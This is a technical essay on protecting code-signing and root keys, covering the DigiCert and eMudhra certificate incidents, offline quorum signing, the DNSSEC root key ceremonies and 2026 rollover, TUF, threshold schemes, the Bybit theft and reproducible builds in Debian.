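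Support staff could use a feature of DigiCert's internal portal to view an account as the customer saw it. They couldn't submit or manage orders through it, which presumably made it seem low-risk. But it showed the initialization codes for Extended Validation (EV) certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered, and anyone with one of these codes could collect the certificate. CAs check a company's identity more strictly before issuing an EV certificate than they do for other certificates.

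DigiCert found and contained the first compromised computer within 24 hours but missed the second for almost two weeks, because the security sensor on it was "absent, degraded, or non-reporting" and raised no alarm. An outside researcher noticed the certificates being misused, reported it and worked with DigiCert's support team, which led DigiCert to the second computer. DigiCert said it was "lucky" that this happened.

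DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, each within 24 hours of discovering the problem with it. It tied 27 of them to the attacker, who had used DigiCert certificates to sign the Zhong Stealer malware family. Members of the security community had reported 11 of the 27, and DigiCert found the other 16 in its own investigation. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them.

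DigiCert responded much faster than the CAs in Kim and colleagues' study. It also had an easier choice of revocation date, because if an attacker has controlled a certificate since its delivery, the CA can date the revocation to the day of issue without breaking any legitimate release.

Hardware storage at the customer's office didn't prevent this attack. The attacker needed a certificate that matched a key the attacker could use, and an approved HSM would have protected that key as well as it protects an honest customer's. DigiCert admitted that it hadn't considered what a compromised support account could do with the codes, and it has since hidden them from staff who view customer accounts. The security firm Expel later attributed the attack to a group it calls CylindricalCanine, part of a larger Chinese cybercrime group. This single case is weak evidence that the 2023 hardware rule pushed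 attackers from stealing keys to stealing certificates.

### eMudhra: private keys cut to one byte

The more serious failure was at eMudhra, a CA in Bengaluru whose root certificates came with Windows, macOS, Firefox, Chrome and the major Linux distributions. An error in a key ceremony left eight of its private keys small enough for anyone to work out. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that they could be recovered in under a second.

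The keys belonged to intermediate CAs. A CA normally uses its root key only rarely, to sign certificates for a few intermediates, which use their own keys to issue certificates to customers. Six of the eight weak intermediates were for websites and two were for code signing. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* notes that Microsoft trusted those two for code signing. Anyone who recovered either key could have issued a certificate in a software company's name and signed malware that Windows would attribute to that company.

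eMudhra published its full incident report on 10 November 2026, and Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, gives a detailed account of it. The company wanted keys for new sites in the US and the EU, but supply problems would have delayed shipping the hardware that held them. It also needed the keys by the end of May 2025 to meet browser deadlines and to have another CA, Sectigo, sign certificates for them. It decided to generate the keys in its existing data centre and move them later. The source HSMs came from Utimaco and those for the US site from Crypto4A, as iTnews reported, so eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to move keys between the two brands.

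The ceremony took place on 30 April 2025 and went wrong in this order:

1. The HSM correctly generated 16 key pairs. Eight were for RSA and eight were for ECDSA, a newer signature method.
2. Staff rehearsed the later transfer by wrapping the keys and unwrapping them again. For this step they switched off the HSM's FIPS-approved mode, which restricts the device to approved ways of working.
3. The script read each unwrapped private key into the ordinary memory of the computer running it, then used the value to create a new key in the HSM. For the ECDSA keys, one line of the script kept only the first byte.
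4. The new, weak keys had almost the same labels as the originals, and staff sent the weak ones for certification.

The HSMs worked properly throughout. eMudhra (2026) correctly stresses that it used HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, a higher level than the code-signing rules require of publishers, but by step 3 the private keys were already outside the HSMs' protection. HSMs that follow PKCS #11 record whether they generated a key or received its value from outside, and that record should have distinguished the weak keys from the originals.

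ECDSA uses points on a curve, which software can add together by a fixed rule. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number, d, and the public key is the sum of d copies of G. Software can compute the public key quickly from d, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from the public key when d has about 116 digits.

A single byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so an attacker can compute G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G, and see which matches the public key in the certificate. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* lists the eight private keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

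### The missing comparison

An HSM returns the public key when it generates a key pair. eMudhra's staff could have recorded a hash of each public key then and compared it with a hash of the public key in the certificate request before the root signed anything. Cutting the private key to one byte gives a different public key, so the hashes would not have matched. The check would have taken a few minutes. eMudhra accepts in its report that either this comparison or a test of the keys' strength would have caught the error.

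The comparison seems a better check than the strength test. A strength test would detect a private key equal to 4, but it would pass a strong key that an attacker had generated elsewhere and slipped into the ceremony. The comparison would detect both. The usual check on a certificate request, that the applicant can sign with the matching private key, did not help because the weak keys produced valid signatures.

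eMudhra already had one person prepare each new certificate and another check it. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), an incident report on the late disclosure of 24 CA certificates created that same day, blames the delay on the second person's review, which needed extra time to be thorough. The certificates became public on 10 May 2025. The reviewer had spent longer than planned on them, but mostly, it seems, on whether they complied with policy.

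The keys then passed two cycles of WebTrust, the main audit scheme for CAs. Such audits are a useful check on procedure, but a procedure can omit an important step. eMudhra pointed out that the Baseline Requirements don't require CAs to compare the certified key with the generated one, so auditors could find the company compliant even if nobody had compared them. An audit also depends on what management claims. emSign's *Independent Assurance Report*, on a ceremony eMudhra held in February 2024, describes the auditor's task as reporting on management's assertion about how it had generated and protected its root keys.

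A researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys and reported them to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on 17 October 2026, almost 18 months after the ceremony. To prove he had the keys, he signed the same message with all eight, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz. Mozilla wrote in its incident report that "the impact of this incident could not be higher", because even unskilled people could recover the keys.

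There is no public evidence that anyone misused the eight eMudhra intermediates. The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026) reports that Google found no certificates from the six website intermediates in the public certificate logs before it blocked them. This is fairly reassuring about attacks on browsers that require certificates to appear in those logs, but not very reassuring about the two code-signing intermediates, because the logs record website certificates. eMudhra said that none of the eight had issued any certificates, but someone who had worked out a key could have issued them without eMudhra's knowledge.

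### The invalid revocation lists

eMudhra had a possible warning within a month of the ceremony. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists, which are signed files naming the certificates that a CA has revoked, for six of its new intermediates. All six signatures were invalid. Sectigo emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but a filter quarantined the message. A second email arrived on 5 June, and eMudhra published corrected lists the next morning. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the incident report on this failure, blames a manual process in which staff had signed the lists with the wrong keys.

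The corrected lists almost certainly carried signatures from the weak keys. The lists belonged to three types of website CA in each of the series G3B and G3C. The weak keys were the ECDSA keys for the B and C series under eMudhra's G3 root, and six of them were for website CAs. If the public key in a certificate is 4G, only the private key 4 can produce signatures that match it. A list that passed the signature check against one of these certificates must therefore have been signed with its weak key. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, also told NDTV that eMudhra had used the weak keys to sign the lists again (*eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*).

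It is less clear which keys had signed the invalid lists. The strong originals are the obvious candidates, because they were in the HSM under nearly the same labels as the weak copies, and their signatures would have failed against certificates that contained the weak public keys. eMudhra's 2025 report is consistent with this explanation, since it says that the keys came "from the issuing environment" but didn't match the ones expected. But the lists would have failed in the same way if someone had used an unrelated key by mistake.

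A common fault is probable, but later accounts don't prove it. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the tracker entry for the weak keys, lists the 2025 report as a related bug. The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* says eMudhra admitted signing a revocation list again with the flawed keys, but it describes a list for the older G1 root. An ECDSA signature and the message it covers narrow the public key to a few candidates, so eMudhra could test for a common fault by comparing the candidates from the invalid lists with the public keys its HSM originally generated.

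After the 2025 incident, eMudhra added an automatic check that each new revocation list matched its certificate. If the strong keys had signed the first lists, the error would have been in the certificates rather than the lists, and this check only made it harder to notice.

### The removal of trust

Browser and operating-system makers first blocked the eight intermediates, then took action against eMudhra's roots. The dates in this table come from Root.cz, iTnews, the New Indian Express, Mahadik and eMudhra's own updates.

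| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Mozilla and Google block the affected website intermediates |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes all eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and Mozilla announces the removal of the root that signed them |
| 27 October | Google's scheduled date for removing the same root from Chrome |
| 7 November | eMudhra revokes another eight key pairs, all RSA |
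| 16 November | Microsoft's date to start removing eMudhra's ten remaining roots; Chrome and Firefox's cutoff for new certificates under the older G1 root |
| 30 November | Apple's date for ending trust in every certificate under G1 |

Microsoft's decisions matter most for signed software because Microsoft trusted the two code-signing intermediates. Chrome and Firefox let existing G1 website certificates run until they expire. On 22 October, five days after Wayne's report, eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website-certificate business. The threat of losing everyone's trust is part of the case for audited issuers, and here software makers carried it out quickly. Removing trust also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. About 30,800 certificates held by one group of US customers depended on the root that browsers removed.

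The eight RSA keys illustrate what an HSM is supposed to provide. In October eMudhra said these keys had taken a different path and were unaffected, but it later found that the script had read them into ordinary memory too. The keys had kept their full length, and the company had no evidence that anyone had taken them. But it could no longer show that it had handled them according to its own rules, so it revoked them. One of these intermediates alone had issued 130 certificates, to universities, a county and others.

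Verifiers also have to be updated to reject compromised certificates. Apple blocked the weak intermediates in October for Safari and for programs that use its security frameworks, but command-line tools such as curl, which programmers use to download files, relied on a separate list of trusted roots. hoakley (2026) reports in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* that Apple updated this list on 9 November for the three newest versions of macOS and on 20 November for earlier versions back to Catalina (2019). Owners of Macs running anything older have to remove the certificates by hand.

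## The case for signing offline with several people

Even when a key is kept in an HSM, an attacker can misuse it through any networked machine that the HSM accepts requests from. A company can close this route by disconnecting the signing machine from everything else, and it can also require a quorum of people to unlock the HSM. An attacker who had every password in the company and could run code on all its servers would then still be unable to request a signature. They would have to corrupt several people, tamper with equipment in a locked room, or hide something in the files that staff carry in. These attacks are slower than sending a request to a server, and much of the work has to be done in person.

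### Signing one release offline

Suppose the backup-software company signs version 4.5 this way, with a quorum of two out of three approvers.

1. The build machine produces the installer and its other files. A program writes a manifest with the version number and each file's name, length and SHA-256 hash.
2. The release manager copies the files and the manifest onto a new write-once disc. A second employee, working from a separate copy of the files, makes the same manifest on another computer and writes its hash on paper.
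3. Someone carries the disc to an isolated checking machine, which recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.
4. The approvers compare the manifest's hash on the screen with the one on paper. They also check that the version number is the one they meant to ship.
5. Two approvers unlock the HSM on the signing machine. It signs the hash of the manifest, and they lock it again.
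6. Someone carries the signature out on a different disc, and a networked machine checks it with the public key before the company publishes the release.

The signing machine needs only the manifest, which is about 20 kilobytes for 200 files. Staff can therefore leave the files themselves on the checking machine, which matters a great deal when the files are checkpoints of a large model.

Step 4 works because the hash on paper travels separately from the disc. If the disc carried both the manifest and its hash, an attacker who altered the disc could change both. But if the build machine produced a malicious installer, both employees would hash the same malicious file and everything would match. To catch that, the second employee would have to rebuild the installer from source instead of copying it.

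### The routes that close, remain and appear

| Attack route | With the key offline and under a quorum |
|---|---|
| Copying the key from a server or code repository | Closed |
| Sending requests to the signing service from a hijacked account | Closed |
| Running malware in a build job that can use the key | Closed, because no build job can use it |
| Poisoning the source code or the build | Remains |
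| Deceiving a CA into certifying the attacker's own key | Remains |
| Bribing or threatening staff | Remains, but takes a quorum |
| Altering the firmware of the HSM or signing computer | Remains |
| Putting malware on the discs or drives that staff carry in | Appears |
| Crafting a manifest that exploits a bug in the signing program | Appears |
| Stopping a quorum from meeting when a release is urgent | Appears |

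An air gap doesn't necessarily stop an HSM with tampered firmware from leaking its key. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who knows that number can work out the private key from the signature. If the firmware generates these numbers in a way the attacker can predict, the attacker can recover the key from the first signature the company publishes. Staff would carry that signature out of the room themselves, and it would still be valid.

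The ceremony's own instructions can be faulty too, as eMudhra's were. Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), a week-long security review, found that the scripts did not check a factory reset well enough to rule out a rogue administrator's key on the device. Someone who had handled the HSM earlier could keep access to it, even if the people in the room followed the script carefully. The reviewers rated this a medium risk.

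### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in June 2010, crossed an air gap and had valid signatures. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where engineers used Windows computers with no internet connection to program the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges.

Stuxnet got around the missing connection because people carried it in on USB drives during their ordinary work. It used a flaw in how Windows displayed the icons of shortcut files, so it ran as soon as someone opened the drive's folder, even if they didn't click on anything. It also hid in project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers.

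Stuxnet's drivers (programs that run with deep access to Windows) had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. In July 2010 researchers found a related driver signed with a key from JMicron, another Taiwanese firm. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so some people speculated that someone had physically stolen the keys, but nobody has publicly established how the attackers got them. If it was a burglary, disconnecting the computers that held the keys would not have helped, but requiring a quorum of several people to sign might have.

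Stuxnet also replaced the software library that Step 7 used to read a controller's program, so engineers who checked for changes saw the original code.

Stuxnet is limited evidence against offline signing. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, spent years on it, and Natanz needed a steady supply of engineering files from outside. A signing machine needs one small file in a fixed format, the manifest. It can refuse USB drives and read the manifest through a camera as a series of QR codes. This leaves less room for malware but doesn't remove the risk. *Keyfork Security Assessment* (Alimi, Bakos Lang and Henry, 2024) examined a key-management tool for air-gapped computers that can read QR codes. It found that turning back the computer's clock disabled the time limit on scanning, so an attacker could retry as often as they liked. The assessment rated the flaw a low risk,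 and the developers fixed it.

### The DNSSEC root key

The best-documented offline signer protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, follows those signatures back to one trust root, the public half of the root zone's key-signing key (KSK). Anyone able to use the private half could forge answers for any domain that resolvers would accept.

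Two organisations share the work of signing the root zone. The US company Verisign holds the zone-signing key, which signs its everyday records. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, keeps the key-signing key (KSK) through IANA, its arm for managing the root zone. The KSK signs only the list of keys, so it can stay in a safe most of the time.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to use the key signing key (KSK). Verisign's Duane Wessels describes a typical meeting in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a request containing the public keys for the next quarter. At the ceremony, staff take a hardware security module (HSM) and a laptop out of a safe and start the laptop from a DVD, which nobody can alter. The volunteers'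 smart cards activate the HSM, and staff plug in a USB drive containing the request.

The laptop then displays the hash of the request, both in its usual form and as a list of words. A Verisign employee proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. Everyone else compares them with the words on the screen. For the last quarter of 2022, the list had 32 words, beginning "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". If the words match, the HSM signs, and the signatures are taken away on a USB drive. Verisign checks them again before using them.

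The roles come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), and the quorums from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

| Role | Number | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site | Runs the script and holds a guard key that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per site | Must accompany the administrator into the ceremony and safe rooms |
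| Safe controller | 4 per site, 2 for each safe | Knows the combination of the equipment safe or the credentials safe, never both |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site, of whom 3 must attend | Holds the key to a deposit box containing one smart card |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in total, of whom 5 can restore backups | Keeps one share of the key that encrypts the backups |

A normal signing takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each of the two safes, and three officers. The officers have no ties to ICANN or Verisign, and no contract requires them to attend.

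The officers' quorum is weaker against burglars than it looks. The officers take home only a metal key, not the smart cards, and the policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. Somebody who broke open the safes and deposit boxes could therefore activate the HSM without any officer's consent. Doing this unnoticed would be very hard, because the cards are in sealed, tamper-evident bags and the rules forbid anyone from being in the room alone. The policy also emphasizes detection, calling "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key completely unacceptable.

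Outsiders can also examine much of what happened. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the HSM's log and a copy of the laptop's operating system. These records are better evidence than an audit certificate alone. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception, but eMudhra's auditors passed its weak keys twice. Small departures from the script seem to be normal. A crypto officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* had served for two years before attending a ceremony without any, and was pleased to see it.

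Ceremony 62 was scheduled for four hours. Four such ceremonies a year total 16 hours, and the HSM has no internet connection even during them.

The root key is unusually well suited to offline signing by several people. It signs a short list of public keys in a fixed format, which a person can check far more easily than an installer, and the laptop can compare each request with the previous one.

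### Changing the root key in 2026

On 11 October 2026, IANA replaced the key that resolvers trust, for only the second time since DNSSEC signing of the root began in 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone, but does not sign |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 starts signing and the old key, KSK-2017, stops |
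| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of KSK-2017 from the root zone |

The long wait gave resolvers time to learn the new key. Many automatically trust a new key once they have seen it signed by the old key for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data about which keys they trust had adopted the new one. Resolvers that don't report are harder to assess.

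An offline key is slow to use in an emergency. The policy requires IANA to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is too slow if a key change has just broken name lookups around the world. The participants in Ceremony 62 therefore signed for several possible outcomes in advance. The ceremony's logs are labelled to show one run for going ahead with the change, one for extending the existing phase, and two for backing out. According to the times in the file names, all four runs began within 16 minutes, about two hours after the ceremony was due to start. Verisign could then choose which signatures to publish. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, operators can postpone or reverse a key change at any point before they revoke the old key.

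IANA did not need to reverse the key change. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete and that problems had been reported on some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two such reports from user forums. One administrator wrote that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so emails had piled up. Another user had an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key.

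Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe the process as smooth and predictable. They work for Verisign and ICANN, which run it, and they wrote before the switch, but the outcome seems to support their description. The process was slow, though. The old key signed for eight years, although IANA now aims to change keys every three. The pandemic disrupted attendance at ceremonies, and IANA abandoned a replacement key it had generated in 2023 because, ICANN explains, moving to new HSMs meant generating another. According to Domain Brief, the next change will also introduce a new signature method, ECDSA.

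### Offline root keys with expiring online keys

Few software companies can hold a ceremony for everything they sign. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates that academic researchers and Tor Project developers published in 2010, reserves the ceremony for the keys that matter most. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Typical storage | Typical lifetime of a signed file |
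|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and quorum for every role | Offline, several people | A year |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of each release file | Offline, or with individual developers | Months |
| Snapshot | The version number of each current targets file | Online | Days |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest snapshot | Online | A day or less |

The user's machine starts with a trusted copy of the root file. To update, it fetches the timestamp file, then the snapshot, then the targets file, and then the installer. The installer's hash has to match the one in the targets file. The machine rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the copy it already has.

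Suppose an intruder takes over the update server and can use both online keys. They can't add a malicious installer, because the list of hashes must be signed with the offline targets keys, but they can hide an urgent fix by signing new timestamp and snapshot files that still point to last month's release. This works only until the targets file expires, when users' machines reject it and the company hears about the problem.

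To recover, the root key holders meet and sign a new root file that lists new online keys. A user's machine accepts the new file only if a quorum from the old root file and a quorum from the new one have signed it. The company does not need a CA or a revocation list and does not have to replace the targets keys or re-sign any installer.

Offline signing by several people works less well where releases are frequent. A package registry that receives a new file every minute can't assemble a quorum for each one. It can either have developers sign their own packages and manage their own keys, or keep a targets key online. If the targets key is online, an intruder who reaches it can sign malware, and the offline root is useful mainly for recovering afterwards.

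### Whether the whole key ever exists

Organisations use several techniques to divide control of a signature, but only some of them ensure that a complete private key never exists in one place where someone could steal it.

Secret sharing splits a key into n pieces, any k of which can rebuild it. The method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the toy RSA private key, 7, with n = 3 and k = 2. The person splitting the key picks a random number, say 3, and computes 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping the remainder after dividing each result by 11. The shares are 10, 2 and 5.

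Any two shares determine a straight line, and the key is its value at x = 0. The step from the first share to the second is −8, which equals 3 in this arithmetic because −8 + 11 = 3. Subtracting that step from the first share's value, 10, gives the key, 7. Someone with only the first share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 10 fits that share with some step. Keyfork's real shares have the same form, with one byte for x and 32 bytes for the value.

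To sign with a key split by secret sharing, the holders have to put it back together, and whoever controls the computer at that moment can copy it. Keyfork's developers considered the hardware trustworthy and told Alimi and colleagues that attacks on the computer's memory were not a concern, so the assessment didn't look for them. Secret sharing suits backups better, because people should rarely need them. The DNSSEC root uses it for the key that encrypts the KSK's backups.

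With multiple signatures, each person has a separate, complete key pair, and the user's machine counts how many have signed. TUF's root role works like this. There is no master key to steal, and everyone can see who approved. But the user's machine has to have all the public keys and a rule for how many signatures to require. Windows accepts an ordinary program with one valid signature from its publisher, so a company can't use this method to make Windows require two signatures out of three.

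With threshold signatures, the user's machine receives a single ordinary signature, although no one device has the whole key. For example, the toy key, 7, can be split into 3 and 4, with one number given to each of two devices. The clean installer's hash was 4. The first device raises the hash to the 3rd power, which gives 64, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The second raises the hash to the 4th power, which gives 256, and divides by 33, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, and dividing that by 33 leaves 16, the same signature that the full key produced.

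This toy version needs both devices, while real schemes can accept any k of n devices. Somebody also had to know the 7 to split it. In a stronger version, called distributed key generation, the devices create their shares together and the complete key never exists.

| Method | Where the whole private key exists | What the user's machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| HSM that a quorum unlocks | In the HSM | One signature |
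| Secret sharing | Wherever staff create or rebuild it | One signature |
| Multiple signatures | Nowhere, as each signer has their own key | At least k signatures |
| Threshold signatures with distributed key generation | Nowhere | One signature |

The DNSSEC root uses the method in the top row. The HSM contains the complete KSK and enforces the 3-of-7 rule, so a serious flaw in the HSM could let an attacker sign without any of the officers.

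### How much a quorum helps

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of the company's three approvers over a year, independently of the others, and must compromise at least two to reach the quorum. The chance of compromising exactly two is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance of compromising all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. The attacker therefore has a 0.725% chance of reaching the quorum, compared with a 5% chance of compromising a single approver.

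If there is also a 1% chance of a failure that affects everyone, such as a bug in the model of signing device they all use, the total risk becomes 1% + 99% × 0.725%, or about 1.7%. The shared failure is a fifth as likely as the compromise of a given approver, yet it makes up more than half of the total risk.

Requiring more approvers does little to reduce this risk. Requiring all three would cut the independent part to 0.0125%, but the total would still be slightly over 1%. Signing would also be less dependable. If each approver is unavailable 5% of the time, the company would fail to gather all three about 14% of the time, compared with 0.725% for any two. A 3-of-7 quorum like the root key's has a total risk of about 1.4% on the same assumptions.

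The percentages are invented, since nobody has good data on how often attackers compromise approvers. Even so, a company with a reasonable quorum should probably make its approvers differ more before it recruits others, for example by having them use devices from different makers, work in different offices and check separate copies of the files.

### Bybit: several approvers and one false display

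In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several people, each with a key in their own hardware device. The approvers all used a website run by another company, Safe, to see what they were signing.

The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the code that Safe's website sent to visitors. The altered code did nothing unusual unless the visitor was using Bybit's wallet. In that case, it showed the approvers a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but sent their devices a transaction that handed control of the wallet to the attackers. The devices couldn't display this transaction in an easily understood form, and three people approved it. Within minutes of the theft, the attackers restored the original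 code on Safe's website.

The shared failure in the calculation above was enough for the attack to succeed. None of the 5% risks occurred, since the attackers did not copy a key or corrupt any of the approvers. A quorum of ten people looking at the same website would very likely have signed too.

Bybit's signers were approving payments, but a software company's approvers can be deceived in the same way if they all read the release hash from one dashboard. At the DNSSEC ceremony, the Verisign employee brings a hash that Verisign computed from its own copy of the file. For a software release, each approver could fetch the files separately and compute the manifest's hash on a computer that the others don't use. The signing device should also show the hash on its own screen, in case the laptop sent it a different one.

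### Checking signatures without a connection

Users' machines can be isolated too. A hospital's equipment or a closed research cluster may have to check signed software that arrives on a disc. The machine can verify the signature offline, but it also relies on revocations and trust roots, and its copies of these go out of date.

Suppose a site imports updates on the 1st of each month and a CA revokes a stolen certificate on the 2nd. The site's machines may accept malware signed with that certificate for about 30 more days, or 40 if staff spend ten days examining each import. A machine last updated in September 2026 would still accept certificates from eMudhra's two weak code-signing intermediates if it trusted them then.

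Old trust roots can also make a machine reject genuine signatures, as the Ubuntu servers and the ASUS router did when the DNSSEC root key changed. Those systems were online, but an isolated resolver can't watch a new key for 30 days, so someone has to bring the key in by hand. IANA publishes a signed file of trust roots for this purpose. The file last changed in November 2024, but IANA replaced its signature in August 2025 and the certificates for checking that signature in May 2026. Staff at an isolated site may therefore need to update what they use to check the trust roots, as well as the trust roots.

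Verification software also goes out of date. NVIDIA signs AICR, a set of tools for computing clusters, and NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* warns that versions of Cosign (a common checking program) older than 3.0.1 can't read the signature records of recent releases. A site with an older copy could therefore reject good software. NVIDIA also publishes a signed record of the known vulnerabilities that it has judged harmless in each AICR image. When it changes a judgement, it replaces the record, but an existing offline copy still contains the old judgement.

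Staff can manage some of this by importing the revocation lists, trust roots and timestamps with each release and setting a maximum age for them. TUF enforces such a limit through expiry dates, so an isolated machine that misses an import stops accepting updates. The machine needs a correct clock, because it will treat expired files as current if its clock is behind.

The site then has to choose how often to import revocation lists. With monthly imports, a revoked certificate can stay usable for up to a month. Daily imports would cut that to a day, but staff would carry about 30 times as many discs across the air gap, and any one of them could bring in malware, as one drive could with Stuxnet.

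## The case for independent rebuilding

Signing offline doesn't help if the build machine has already produced a malicious installer. To catch this, the company can have separate builders compile the same source on separate machines. It then signs the release only if all the builds are identical, byte for byte.

Suppose a company has three builders compile each release: its own build machine, one at a cloud provider it doesn't otherwise use, and one belonging to an outside auditor. If an intruder changes the output of one builder, its hash will no longer match the others. The same mismatch would have appeared at SolarWinds if a second machine had compiled the clean source. To get malware signed, the intruder has to break into all three builders and make the same change in each. If each builder independently has the invented 5% risk of compromise from the quorum example, the chance that all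 three are compromised is 0.0125%.

Independent rebuilding needs no secret key, so anyone with the source and the build instructions can do it without the company's permission. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, thinks outsiders could check packages on PyPI, Python's main package registry, with no extra work for the uploaders. He adds that recording the tools used in each build is useful even when a rebuild doesn't match exactly, because people can then find the packages built with a tool that later turns out to be compromised.

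Requiring all three builders to agree lets one broken machine delay an urgent fix. The company could accept two matches out of three, but an intruder would then need to compromise only two machines. Under either rule, the builders share the source code and usually the compiler, and malicious code in either can make all three produce the same malicious result.

### Why honest builds differ

Two honest builders rarely get identical files without some preparation. The most common reason is that the files include the time they were built, according to *Timestamps*, a guide from Reproducible Builds, the project that develops most of these techniques. Two installers built five minutes apart then differ in a few bytes and have unrelated hashes.

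The usual fix is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If developers last changed the source at midnight UTC on 1 May 2026, every builder sets it to 1,777,593,600, and tools that support the setting write that date instead of the current one. For tools that don't, a program called strip-nondeterminism can rewrite the dates afterwards. Another program, libfaketime, gives the build a false clock, but this causes errors if any step measures elapsed time. The false clock caused problems for the Tor Browser when several parts compiled at once.

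Other differences have their own fixes:

| Cause | Fix |
|---|---|
| The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the packing tool follows that order | Sort the list before packing |
| The compiler writes the name of the build folder into debugging information | Use the same folder everywhere, or remove the name |
| Different compiler or library versions produce different machine code | Record every version and have rebuilders install exactly those |
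| The time zone or language settings affect the output | Give every builder the same settings |
| The output contains random values or leftover contents of memory | Set the values explicitly |

Signatures inside a product make it harder to rebuild an identical copy. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that smartphone firmware may contain a boot loader that the maker signs halfway through the build. Making an ECDSA signature's secret number predictable would give repeatable bytes but expose the private key. There are safe ways to make repeatable signatures, but they require the private key, which an outside rebuilder doesn't have. The maker can publish the signature separately, so that rebuilders can copy it into their own version before they compare the two.

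When two files still differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both and shows where. Somebody then has to check whether the difference is something harmless, such as a date, or a back door.

### How much of Debian can be rebuilt

Debian, a Linux distribution with more than 37,000 source packages, has worked on reproducible builds longer than most. In its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, and fixes to a few shared tools raised that to 67% by January 2014, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Progress since then has taken thousands of small repairs, and *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility.

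Debian runs two tests. The older one builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions, to find anything that could cause a difference. The newer one tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes. For each package, a program called rebuilderd reads the build machine's record of its tools and their versions, installs the same versions, compiles the source and compares the result with the published file. Only the newer test can reveal a compromised build machine at Debian, because the older one doesn't check that machine's output.

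These are the results for ordinary 64-bit PCs. Forky is the next Debian release and trixie is the current one.

| Test | Date | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Varied conditions, forky | June 2026 | 95.4% |
| Published files, forky | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Published files, trixie | May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Published files, trixie security updates | May 2026 | 82.7% |

The first row comes from Reproducible Builds and the others from Levsen. The security updates are a small group, with only 15 source packages failing, but they are the files users are in the greatest hurry to install.

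A low reproducibility score can also result from a problem in the test system. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report from May 2026, gave a score of 75.7% for Debian's development version on PCs, with 21% of packages failing to compile. Reproducible Builds (2026), in its report for the same month, describes a huge spike in build failures that a volunteer fixed by adding one missing component to the test system. The missing component probably explains the low score.

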